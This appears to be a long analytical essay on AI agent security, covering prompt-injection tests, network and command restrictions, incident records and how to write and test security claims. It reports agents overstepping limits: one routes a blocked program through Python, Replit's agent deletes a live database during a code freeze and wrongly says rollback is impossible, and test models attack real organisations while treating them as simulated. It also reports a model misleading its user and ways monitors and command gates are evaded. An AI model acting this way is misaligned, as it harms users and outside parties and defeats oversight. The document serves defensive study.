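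The attacker's position explains much of this. Auto mode's review requests pass through the same malicious router. The planning mode's read-only rule is only an instruction in the prompt, so the harness doesn't enforce it. Switching between these modes changes protections that this attacker already bypasses. The experiment left out manual approval, and it can't show smaller differences because every result was at the limit of the scale. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a stricter mode helps against every adversary.

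Removing approval can also add very little risk when something else enforces the rules. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, recorded no unpermitted transfers out of 69,297 behind an enforcement layer. The layer's policy denied only 187 of the 25,640 calls it evaluated. Kolluri and colleagues likewise reduced approvals while keeping the same security policy.

Dropping approval raises risk a lot for an agent whose model is easily misled and whose reviewer was its main protection. The evidence doesn't support a fixed jump in risk for agents in general, so a scheme that assigns one would overstate the change for some agents and understate it for others.

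### From a closed to an open network

The network result is easier to explain, because an attack that needs to send data to an outside server can't succeed if the agent has no route to that server. With the network restricted, attack success was zero in five of the six harnesses and 5% in gptme. With it open, the rate was 100% in Codex and Claude Code, 50% in Qwen Code and Copilot, and 25% or less in the other two.

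Restricting the network can also interfere with legitimate work. In one task, the user asks the agent to repair a project's list of software packages, which requires downloading them from a registry. Installing the packages also triggers a hidden script that sends data to the attacker. In Claude Code, restricting the network reduced attack success on this task from 100% to zero, but the share of work completed fell from 96% to 76% because the harness blocked the registry along with the attacker's server.

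Across both network tasks and all six harnesses, the agents passed 162 fewer work checks with the restriction on, and 161 of those checks involved a required network connection. On code that ran locally, passes fell from 437 to 436 out of 480. Removing network access might therefore have almost no effect on the work of an agent that doesn't need it.

Opening network access is the best candidate for a real jump in risk, because the agent goes from having no way to send data out to having one. But the jump may come before the network is fully open. A developer can choose an intermediate setting, such as allowing only the package registry. If an attacker can receive data through that one permitted site, as in EchoLeak, most of the risk may arrive with the first permitted address, and opening the rest may add little. If the attacker can't receive data through the registry, the rise would come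 later, when more addresses are allowed. Testing a given agent with a closed network, a registry-only network and an open one could show which happens.

The command test shows how a restriction can leave a route open. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only listed commands, attack success fell from 98.1% to 50.0%, and completed work fell by 1.5 points. In one run, Qwen Code's harness blocked the agent from running an unauthorised checking program. The agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list, and produced all three of the attacker's effects. It also passed all six checks on its real work, so a user who looked only at the finished code would have had no reason to worry. In another run with the same settings, the agent completed the task without using the program.

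The effect of the command list ranged from a 5-point reduction in gptme to a 77-point reduction in Claude Code. Results varied even more when Zhu and colleagues limited which folders the agent could use. Attack success fell from 100% to zero in Codex but stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. Two companies could therefore adopt the same recommended control and get almost opposite results, depending on how their harness implements it.

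Blocking specific dangerous commands worked better in these tests than allowing only listed commands. It reduced attack success from 41.7% to 1.3% and raised completed work by 5.2 points. Part of that increase came from reports that would otherwise have been invalid because they contained material copied from a secret signing key. Like the other comparisons, this one used its own two tasks. A determined attacker could also look for a harmful command that nobody had thought to block.

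### From advising to acting

In HarnessSecurity-Bench, letting a read-only agent make changes raised attack success from 0.8% to 8.3% and roughly doubled the work it completed. The increase was small because the planted attack succeeded in only 10 of 120 checks even with write access, which left little for a read-only mode to prevent. The attacks in these two tasks were also limited to altering protected records, and a single successful attack could do more damage if the agent can delete a database.

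The drop in work checks passed in read-only mode is easier to interpret. Of the 367 checks that the agents no longer passed, 347 required them to save a change. An agent can't repair a program without editing it, so comparing the two modes on repair tasks mostly confirms that read-only agents suit other work.

#### A threshold in human performance

Researchers looked for a threshold near this point long before language-model agents existed. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared how people performed with different degrees of automation. It divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In medicine, these might be an alert about a symptom, a diagnosis, a recommended treatment and a pump that delivers the drug.

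The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did. It then measured how consistently the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (average tau of 0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

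Six of the experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects actions. In those six, the figures were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that the harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. They suggested that people who still choose the actions themselves understand the situation better.

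The tau of −0.90 shows that performance fell very consistently across the boundary, but not how far it fell. Tau uses only ranks, so a small consistent fall would give the same figure as a large one. The researchers also picked out these six experiments after seeing the overall results, and not all 18 experiments measured what happened after a failure.

Researchers dispute whether the effect holds outside the laboratory. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale simulator and didn't find it. In an earlier exchange, they had questioned whether laboratory data can be used to predict performance in complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack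 Effect* that the simulator study didn't properly test the claim. Three of the four people who wrote the reply had also worked on the meta-analysis.

The boundary also comes before the step from advising to acting, because recommending an action counts as selecting it. For the mail assistant, it would lie between a digest that summarises messages and one that proposes replies, which are Gartner's first two levels. If the finding applies to AI agents, a user may become less able to take over when the assistant fails as soon as it starts recommending replies, before it has permission to send any. However, the experiments tested how people perform after a breakdown and did not include attackers.

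#### Pressure, lost rules and opportunity

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that varied an agent's opportunity to act and, separately, two other conditions. Five models worked on simulated jobs, such as sorting a mailbox where the agent had no authority to delete messages. There was no attacker, and the agent could always finish or stop safely without breaking a rule.

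The experiment had three factors, each either present or absent:

- Pressure: the prompt adds urgency, such as a deadline.
- Lost rules: the agent's context no longer includes the limits on its authority.
- Opportunity: the agent is technically able to take an unauthorised action.

An agent can lose its rules in ordinary use. During a long job, the harness may replace earlier text with a summary to save space, and the summary may keep the goal but leave out what the agent must not do. Ying and colleagues imitated this by omitting the rules. They counted a failure only when an unauthorised action took effect in the simulation.

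Six kinds of job, five models, eight combinations of factors and five repetitions made 1,200 runs. In the 600 runs with no opportunity, there were no failures, and there couldn't have been any. The other 600 divide as follows, with the first row calculated from the published totals:

| With an unauthorised action available | No added pressure | Added pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Rules still in the agent's context | 8.7% | 10.0% |
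| Rules lost | 49.3% | 60.7% |

Ying and colleagues describe lost rules and opportunity as strongly compounding, and report an interaction of 45.7 percentage points. Averaging over pressure, the calculation is

(55.0 − 0) − (9.3 − 0) = 45.7

Both zeros come from runs in which failure was impossible. The figure therefore measures only the effect of losing the rules when the agent has something to misuse, and any such effect, however small, would have looked like compounding. The combination still matters in practice, since neither lost rules nor a dangerous tool did nearly as much harm alone. Similarly, in the heartbeat study, a false post affected later sessions only if the agent had also saved it.

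Pressure is a fairer test, since failures were possible with and without it. It raised the failure rate by about 1 point when the rules were present and 11 when they were missing. The gap suggests some compounding, but the relative increases are similar, at roughly 15% and 23%. The effect varied by model, and one of the five did slightly better under pressure when the rules were missing.

The comparison between the rows matters more for the step from advising to acting. Making an unauthorised action available raised the failure rate from zero to 9.3% when the agent still had its rules, and from zero to 55.0% when it didn't. The change in permissions was the same in both cases, so a level scheme that counts only write access would rank them equally despite a nearly sixfold difference in risk.

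In ten new kinds of job, all with pressure and an available unauthorised action, agents failed in 62% of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 with the rules restored. Ying and colleagues then tested summaries on the four jobs with the highest failure rates. Agents had no failures in 100 runs when the summary kept the rules, compared with 87% when it left them out. The failures therefore came from losing the rules rather than from shortening the context itself, and a harness can easily copy the rules into every summary.

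Keeping the rules in the prompt still doesn't guarantee that agents will follow them. In the original six jobs, agents broke rules stated in the prompt in 28 of 300 runs.

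## Do real incidents match the level an agent was assigned?

In the tests above, the researchers knew exactly what each agent could do, but a company that runs an agent may know only the level given in its documentation. The agent's effective autonomy, the independence it has in operation, can be higher than that level.

The mail assistant may have more autonomy than its documentation shows. Suppose the documentation describes it as asking before it sends. If the user approves every message by habit, the assistant in practice sends messages without review. If the developer gives it a password that also opens the customer database, which only staff are supposed to edit, it could change customer records with nobody involved. A test copy could email real customers if someone left its network open by mistake. The password and the network are errors in permissions, but they also raise effective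 autonomy, because the agent can now do alone what its owners had reserved for people or ruled out altogether.

### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

The Agent Incident Registry, the catalogue that includes EchoLeak, labels each event with the autonomy the agent showed in it. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation from it. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the researchers could not measure how often two people would independently agree. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

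They code autonomy by the authority the agent exercised in the event, "not the product's advertised maximum". This makes sense because a product can run in several modes, and its marketing doesn't show which one was in use. EchoLeak counts as an assistant case because an employee had asked Copilot a question. A bot that chose and published posts in a continuous loop counts as fully autonomous.

Under this rule, if a user switches off an approval gate and the agent then does damage, the incident isn't counted in the approval-gated category. That category will therefore look safer than the products sold with a gate. Because each record has a single autonomy label, the registry also can't show how often agents exceed the level their owners assigned.

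The table covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. The totals come from adding up the paper's published counts.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Records with real harm | Records of real attacks or accidents | Of those, with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 | 6 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 | 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 | 40 |
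| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 | 30 |

The share of records with real harm rises from 8% to 54%, but this doesn't strongly support the level schemes, because the mix of sources differs between levels. Most of the records without real harm are flaws that researchers found and reported, usually before anyone suffered. These flaws make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Among real attacks and accidents, harm is common at every level. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the whole catalogue to give every level the same mix of sources, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These figures are also uncertain because the approval-gated group has few real attacks and accidents.

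The counts also can't be turned into a rate. The rate of harm at a level is

(harmful events at that level) / (agent runs at that level)

and the registry has no figure for the bottom line. It has 40 harmful semi-autonomous events and 2 approval-gated ones. If agents run semi-autonomously 20 times as often as they run with approval, the two rates are equal, and if the ratio is 50, the approval-gated agents are the more dangerous ones. The top line is incomplete as well. Companies seldom report a control that worked, and a campaign with thousands of victims still gets one record.

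Permissions might explain the harm better than autonomy does, but the registry doesn't have the data to test that either. Tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and for 390 of them the source doesn't show how the controls performed. The registry is more useful for finding kinds of failure that security tests leave out. It has 92 accidents with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm, and a test that uses only planted instructions would cover none of them.

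### The Replit database

Kumar and colleagues use an accident of this kind as their example of partial autonomy. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the live database. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, within a task Lemkin had delegated.

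Under a code freeze, an agent should be read-only, which is Gartner's level 1 or 2, but Replit's agent was working at level 4. The freeze was only an instruction from Lemkin, and no software enforced it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time, so an agent with access to the test data could also alter the live data.

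Authorisation failed, but recoverability held. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data even though the agent had told him he couldn't roll back the deletion. According to heise online, he still lost about 100 hours of work.

A lower autonomy level might have helped, because Lemkin could have refused the destructive command if the harness had asked him to approve every one. But he might have approved it anyway, since the command the agent later named, "npm run db:push", doesn't mention deletion. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode. That mode would suit a code freeze better, as long as the harness enforces it.

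Narrower permissions would have prevented the loss without relying on anyone's attention. In a post quoted by NDTV, Masad wrote that Replit was separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Current documentation from Replit describes an agent that works on the development database and, for most apps, reads production data through a read-only copy. That supports a guarantee:

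The agent reads a read-only copy of the production database, so it cannot delete production data from its session as long as that session has no other access to the production database.

The guarantee covers the session but not the code the agent writes. A published app has its own connection to the production database, so a faulty app could still delete the data once the user publishes it. The agent can also read production data, so confidentiality depends on other controls.

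### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, two organisations reported that agents had acted against real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The organisations had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its account as *Incident Report*. Anthropic's fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

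| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | Attack only the simulated network; use the internet to download tools | Attack only the simulated network; no internet |
| Instructions to the agent | No limits on how to use the internet | A statement that it had no internet access, but no list of permitted targets |
| Actual access | Open internet, as planned | Open internet, through a misconfiguration |
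| Runs with unauthorised actions | 10 of 122 | 7, across four incidents |
| Property that failed | Authorisation | Authorisation, and the confidentiality of outside organisations' data |
| How it came to light | General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic | Staff searched records of past tests |

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions and found no resulting harm, partly because a person outside the institute rejected an agent's proposal. But Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems.

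Both organisations meant the agents to work unattended, and the agents did. Feng and colleagues would put them at level 5 both as designed and in operation, so the assigned level was accurate but gave no warning of the incidents. The mistake was in the access the agents had. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls the AISI case an authority failure, because the agents used access they already had to go beyond their task. It contrasts this with OpenAI's July 2026 incident, a containment failure in which models broke through their isolation. Anthropic's case falls between the two, since its models were supposed to be isolated but no barrier was in place.

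AISI's figures include the total number of runs, which the registry lacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs for its model Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. All the agents had open internet access and worked without supervision, so neither condition explains the difference between models. The Mythos 5 rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left online.

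Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about four in 100,000. This doesn't show that Anthropic's set-up was thousands of times safer than AISI's, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, while AISI's covers one challenge on which some runs were misconfigured to look unsolvable.

#### Would a lower autonomy level have helped?

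Requiring approval for every step would have been slow, since Anthropic reports that each of its seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The approver might also have made the same mistake as the model, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew that the network was open. In one test the fictional target had the same name as a real company, so a reviewer who believed the network was sealed could easily have approved an action against the real one.

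In another incident, the lengths Mythos 5 went to would probably have alerted a human participant, according to Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Requiring approval only for connections to outside systems would have meant far fewer prompts. But the software would have to recognise such a connection to ask about it, and in Anthropic's tests it could then have blocked the connection instead.

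#### Would narrower permissions have helped?

For Anthropic's tests, the answer is almost certainly yes. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The intended permissions were already narrow enough, but nobody had checked that they were enforced. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and, by default, to allow no outside connection except to the model itself.

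The same check would have found nothing wrong at AISI, where the network was open on purpose. To prevent the unauthorised activity, the institute would have had to give the agents less access than it had planned, for example by installing their tools beforehand. A list of approved sites might not have been enough, because much of the activity took place on GitHub, where programmers download tools but can also post material and contact other people. The harness would have had to allow downloads from GitHub and block everything else there.

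AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has since gone further by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). It did so after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions.

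#### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and Anthropic had not told its models which systems were in scope. In July Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments support this more for Claude Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the recorded runs partway through and changed the evidence the model saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 carried on despite stronger hints that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

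*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from simulated copies of AISI's own test. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A model's own judgement about harm is therefore an unreliable safeguard, even when that judgement is correct.

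Wording can still reduce the risk. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the first instruction still applies, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Anthropic changed its view of how much the models contributed to the incidents. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. The revision matters for training, but a sealed network would have prevented the incidents under either explanation. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

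#### Would a monitor have stopped it?

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring raised the alert, because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI has since added a live monitor, which could have detected the activity sooner.

Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions before they run, caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic built or chose these tests after it knew what had happened,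 so the results are better evidence about repeats of these incidents than about new ones.

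## How do you write and test a security claim for one agent?

In the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, the agents had the autonomy their owners intended, and the problems came from what they could reach. A security claim for one agent therefore has to start from the running system. The writer lists what the agent can do, splits the work by kind of action, writes and tests a claim for each property, and decides when each claim will no longer be valid.

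Two versions of the mail assistant serve as examples, one that drafts replies when the user asks and a standing agent that answers meeting requests without asking anyone.

### List what the running agent can do

The list of permissions should come from the agent's credentials and the harness's configuration, because the documentation may be wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for agents at banks, called a profile. Each important entry is marked as measured, checked against the configuration, copied from a signed document or merely vouched for. If a policy grants read-only access but the agent's credential can also write, the profile records the conflict.

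The list should also cover anything that would let the agent switch off its own controls. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), a gate checks each shell command before it runs. An agent with shell access could edit the configuration that installs the gate, but neither mail assistant has that access.

The security claim next lists the agent's triggers and approval gates, and then the kinds of action. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, from reading data to delegating work to other agents, and give each agent a list of permitted classes and a list of prohibited ones. The prohibited list gives a tester something to attempt. Hsu and colleagues rank actions by how hard they are to undo and leave data theft out of scope, so the claim also has to state where data can go.

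| | Drafting assistant | Standing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | The user asks | A new message arrives |
| Can read | All mail except the drafts folder; the full calendar | That one message; the user's free times for the next two weeks |
| Can change or send | Saves new drafts | Replies once to the message's sender |
| Cannot | Send, edit or delete mail, open web pages, keep notes | Open other mail, attach files, choose a recipient, delete, open web pages, keep notes |
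| Approval gate | The user opens each draft and sends it personally | None |

Gartner would put the drafting assistant at level 2 and the standing one at level 4.

### Write one claim for each property

The adversary in both tables below is someone who can only send the user email. Each row also gives the assumption that seems most likely to fail. The drafting assistant comes first:

| Property | Claim | Enforcer | Weakest assumption | Test |
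|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The adversary cannot make the assistant send private data out | The mail server refuses to send for it; the harness has no web tool | The draft viewer loads nothing external | Try to send and to fetch a page; open a draft containing an outside image |
| Instruction integrity | No guarantee: hidden text can change a draft | None | None | Measure how often planted instructions change a draft |
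| Authorisation | It can only read and save drafts, though it may read more than the task needs | Mail server and harness | The credential allows nothing else | Request every prohibited action |
| State integrity | Nothing carries over in the assistant's own memory | The harness starts each session empty and hides old drafts | The model provider's memory feature is off | Plant a marker in one session and look for it in the next prompt |
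| Recoverability | The user can delete anything it creates | The harness allows new drafts but no edits or deletions | The user notices a bad draft before sending it | Compare the mailbox before and after |

The standing assistant needs different claims:

| Property | Claim | Enforcer | Weakest assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The adversary learns only the user's free times | The harness loads nothing else private into the session | The assistant's standing instructions contain no secrets | Put markers in other mail and appointments; search prompts and replies for them |
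| Instruction integrity | A message can steer only the reply to its own sender | The harness gives each message its own session and fills in the recipient | The mail server rejects forged senders | Send a hostile and an ordinary message together; see whether the ordinary reply changes |
| Authorisation | One reply per message and 20 a day; no guarantee about what a reply promises | The harness keeps the count | A retry cannot produce a second reply | Retry while the first request is pending; attempt a 21st reply |
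| State integrity | No message changes what later sessions read | The harness keeps no memory | An outsider's invitation does not block time until the user accepts it | Send an invitation and check the free times |
| Recoverability | No guarantee: nobody can recall a sent reply | None | None | Check that the user's log contains every reply |

Some cells contain no guarantee, and the author should leave them that way instead of listing the system prompt as an enforcer.

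The standing assistant is more autonomous than the drafting assistant, but its confidentiality claim is stronger. If hidden text causes the drafting assistant to put a salary into a draft addressed to a stranger, its claim still holds, even though the salary leaks when the user presses send. The standing assistant can't leak the salary because it never has it. This restriction also makes it less useful, since it can arrange a meeting but can't find a contract or answer a question about last month's invoice. It could still agree to something foolish in the user's name.

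### Test the enforcer without the model

A claim about an enforcer should hold even if an attacker completely controls the model. The tester can therefore replace the model with a short script that requests the forbidden actions directly. If the mail server sends a forbidden message that the script requested, the claim is false, even if the real model would never request it.

Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, tested controls this way for agents whose last action had timed out, so that they didn't know whether an invoice, say, had gone out. A program tried every sequence of up to four calls chosen from seven actions. That makes

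1 + 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,801

sequences, and running each in 54 combinations of task type, starting state and control gives 151,254 cases. Longer sequences could still fail.

The check found that a retry can cause a duplicate even when it correctly reuses the original request's identifier. Some services prevent this by reserving the identifier as soon as the request arrives. Others only look for completed requests with the same identifier, so a retry can finish while the original is still pending, and the original then goes through too. With a mail server of the second kind, the standing assistant could send the same reply twice.

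Tests with the real model should record separately what the model requested, what the harness decided and what took effect. Otherwise the harness could get credit for stopping attacks that the model ignored. Retinraj gives a defence no credit when the unprotected model never attempts anything harmful. None of the three OpenAI models tested did so in 324 attack runs, so Retinraj makes no claim about how well the defences work on them.

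Gates that judge commands by their wording also need to be tested with reworded commands. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous shell commands in 59 ways that kept their effect. Their gate detected 75% of the rewrites, or 52% when each of the eight rewriting techniques counts equally. It missed all three rewrites that split the work into steps that were each harmless alone. The mail assistants' tools accept only a few fixed fields, so an attacker has much less to reword.

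### What a clean test proves

Where a table has no enforcer, a measured rate is the best available evidence, and the result may be zero. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean, independent trials | Upper bound on the true rate |
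|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.42% |

(Shayoni and colleagues' formula gives slightly higher figures because it is for a two-sided interval.) For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark plan for agents that manage networks, uses this rule to calculate how many runs a claim requires, and other testers could do the same. For example, claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials.

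The first row applies to users who stop checking an agent after ten clean approvals, which is a common habit. Taneja and Weber point out that these users can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

The 720 attempts against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test came from running 72 scenarios ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario are independent, the bound is 0.42%. If they always succeed or fail together, the test has only 72 trials and the bound is 4.1%. The correct bound is probably in between. A standard correction divides 720 by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.5, that leaves about 131 effective trials and a bound of about 2.3%. However, you can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes.

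Even 72 may be too high a count if several scenarios use the same trick. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. The choice of unit can greatly change the conclusion. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms among 20 components of a system, which bounds the false-alarm rate at 13.9%, and none among 54 finer divisions of the same data, which bounds it at 5.4%. It bases its safety claim on the 20 components, the more cautious choice.

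An attack success rate of zero can also come from an agent that does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the records showed that the model often put off financial tasks that lacked details. The researchers then told the model it had enough information to act, so that they would not mistake inaction for resistance. Anyone testing the mail assistant should likewise report how many ordinary emails it answered.

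*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of trials, some harms are too rare for a test that finds no harm to be informative. For example, if a leak happens once in 100,000 messages, a test of 1,000 messages will find no leaks 99% of the time.

### Attackers who adapt

The 0.42% and 4.1% figures don't cover an attacker who changes tactics after seeing the defence. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a mail agent whose user had asked only for a summary. The agent refused a fixed hostile email, but sent an unauthorised message after an automated attacker revised the email over three rounds.

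An attacker can also simply wait. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers a test that passes an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, after which the system handles H tasks with no further inspection. Let v be the rate of harmful events under attack and p the rate without one. An attacker who does nothing until the system passes, and keeps access afterwards, can expect to cause at least

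H(v − p)(1 − γ)

extra harmful events. With H = 1,000, v = 5%, p = 0 and γ = 5%, that is about 48. A stricter test does not lower this figure if it still passes unattacked systems as often. For a mail assistant the assumption is hardly exotic, since anyone can hold back an email until next month.

Continued monitoring helps. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, though the agent also carried out fewer tasks. A claim that rests on an enforcer is stronger because it already accounts for the worst request the model could make. To break it, an attacker has to defeat one of its assumptions, for example by forging a sender's address.

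### Evidence that a person is really reviewing

The drafting assistant needs a claim about its user, because only the user can stop a poisoned draft from reaching a stranger. In Hsu and colleagues' five-tier scheme, the middle tier, T2, is for agents whose every important action needs a person's approval. But an agent gets that rating only if the approval log shows that people review its proposals. If they approve by reflex, the agent is rated T3, even if its software settings require approval. T3 is for agents that handle the task themselves and ask for help when they need it.

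Testers look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted errors. A planted error is a harmless but materially wrong proposal, which the software intercepts before it can take effect. For the mail assistant, a planted error could be a draft that gives a customer the wrong delivery date.

Delay and rejection rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A reviewer who took ten minutes may have been away for most of that time, and the 97% approval rate among Anthropic's users is just as ambiguous. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer. Anthropic ran a test of this kind by swapping a command, and the 13.6% catch rate would be hard to reconcile with T2.

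Testing a reviewer with planted errors also requires a large sample. If the reviewer catches all k errors, the 95% lower bound on the catch rate is 0.05^(1/k). If the mail user sees one planted error a week and catches every one, the bound is only 47% after four weeks and 86% after 20. Planting errors more often would provide enough data sooner, but it might also make the user unusually alert. A bank with 50 analysts could collect 200 results in a month, though a good average could hide a few analysts who approve everything.

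Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which log patterns indicate careful review, or whether people's responses to planted errors predict how they handle real ones. They want protections that stop employers from using the results to punish staff. An oversight claim also needs an accurate display, such as the card that Irshad and colleagues built.

A valid profile does not guarantee that a bank's agent is secure. Hsu and colleagues explicitly leave it to other frameworks to judge whether cybersecurity is adequate. An agent could have substantive approvals and a valid profile and still leak customer data through an image URL.

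### When a claim expires

The profile has two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts. In both, the claim lasts for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that can void it include a new use, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, and a new model or harness that could behave differently.

For the mail assistants, it makes sense to void each claim separately. A new model voids every measured rate and may void the evidence about the user, because people may read more polished drafts less carefully. It doesn't affect the claim that the mail server refuses to send. A new tool or a broader credential reopens every row. A change to the harness does too, unless the tester reruns the scripts and they still fail to do anything forbidden. Running the scripts takes little enough effort to do after every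 update.

The expiry date protects against changes that nobody noticed, such as a calendar setting that now accepts invitations automatically. When the standing assistant's claims expire, the harness should let it save drafts but not send them until somebody renews the claims.

### Autonomy certificates

A customer or another company may want to rely on a claim without repeating this work. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, should issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument supported by evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests before granting the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it if the agent's tools or environment changed.

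Other developers and agents could read the certificate to learn what to expect from the agent. Someone combining agents from several companies, for example, could see which ones stop and wait for a person. An independent issuer also has less reason than the developer to rate the agent generously.

The proposed evaluation doesn't quite measure what the certificate states. It finds the least help an agent needs to succeed at a set of tasks, while the certificate sets a maximum on how independently the agent behaves. An agent might need help with hard tasks and still act alone on easy ones when it shouldn't. An approval gate in the harness would be much stronger evidence that the agent stays within the maximum. Even a correct certificate would rank the standing assistant above the drafting one, and it wouldn't show that only the drafting one can read the user's salary.

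### An expiring record of authority

Within one organisation, a security team can keep a table with a row for each workflow. Each row sets separate autonomy levels for reading, changing, sending, spending and deleting, and names the person responsible for the agent. It also records the approval gate, the remaining risk, the events that would require a new decision and an expiry date. After that date, any action the agent could previously take alone needs a person's approval until the named person renews the row.

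Such a record is easy to start, since two or three rows are enough, and it helps people notice authority that everyone has forgotten. Someone might have noticed the old accountant's address at the first renewal. Setting a level for each action also avoids assigning a single level to an assistant that can read freely but isn't allowed to send.

But the record only documents a decision, and the team still has to configure the software to enforce it. The usual reason for granting more autonomy, a quarter without incidents, can also be weak evidence. If the agent took 40 actions that quarter, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 7.2%, and perhaps nobody attacked it. If the agent goes back to human approval at expiry, its safety depends on how well the approver judges its actions.

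### Harder tests at higher levels

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, would tie testing directly to autonomy. Their June 2026 proposal has four levels, at which an agent suggests actions, plans them, executes them within limits, or works alone and reports afterwards. If level j is higher than level i, an agent at level j must face more test scenarios and reach a higher pass mark:

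|S(j)| > |S(i)| and θ(j) > θ(i)

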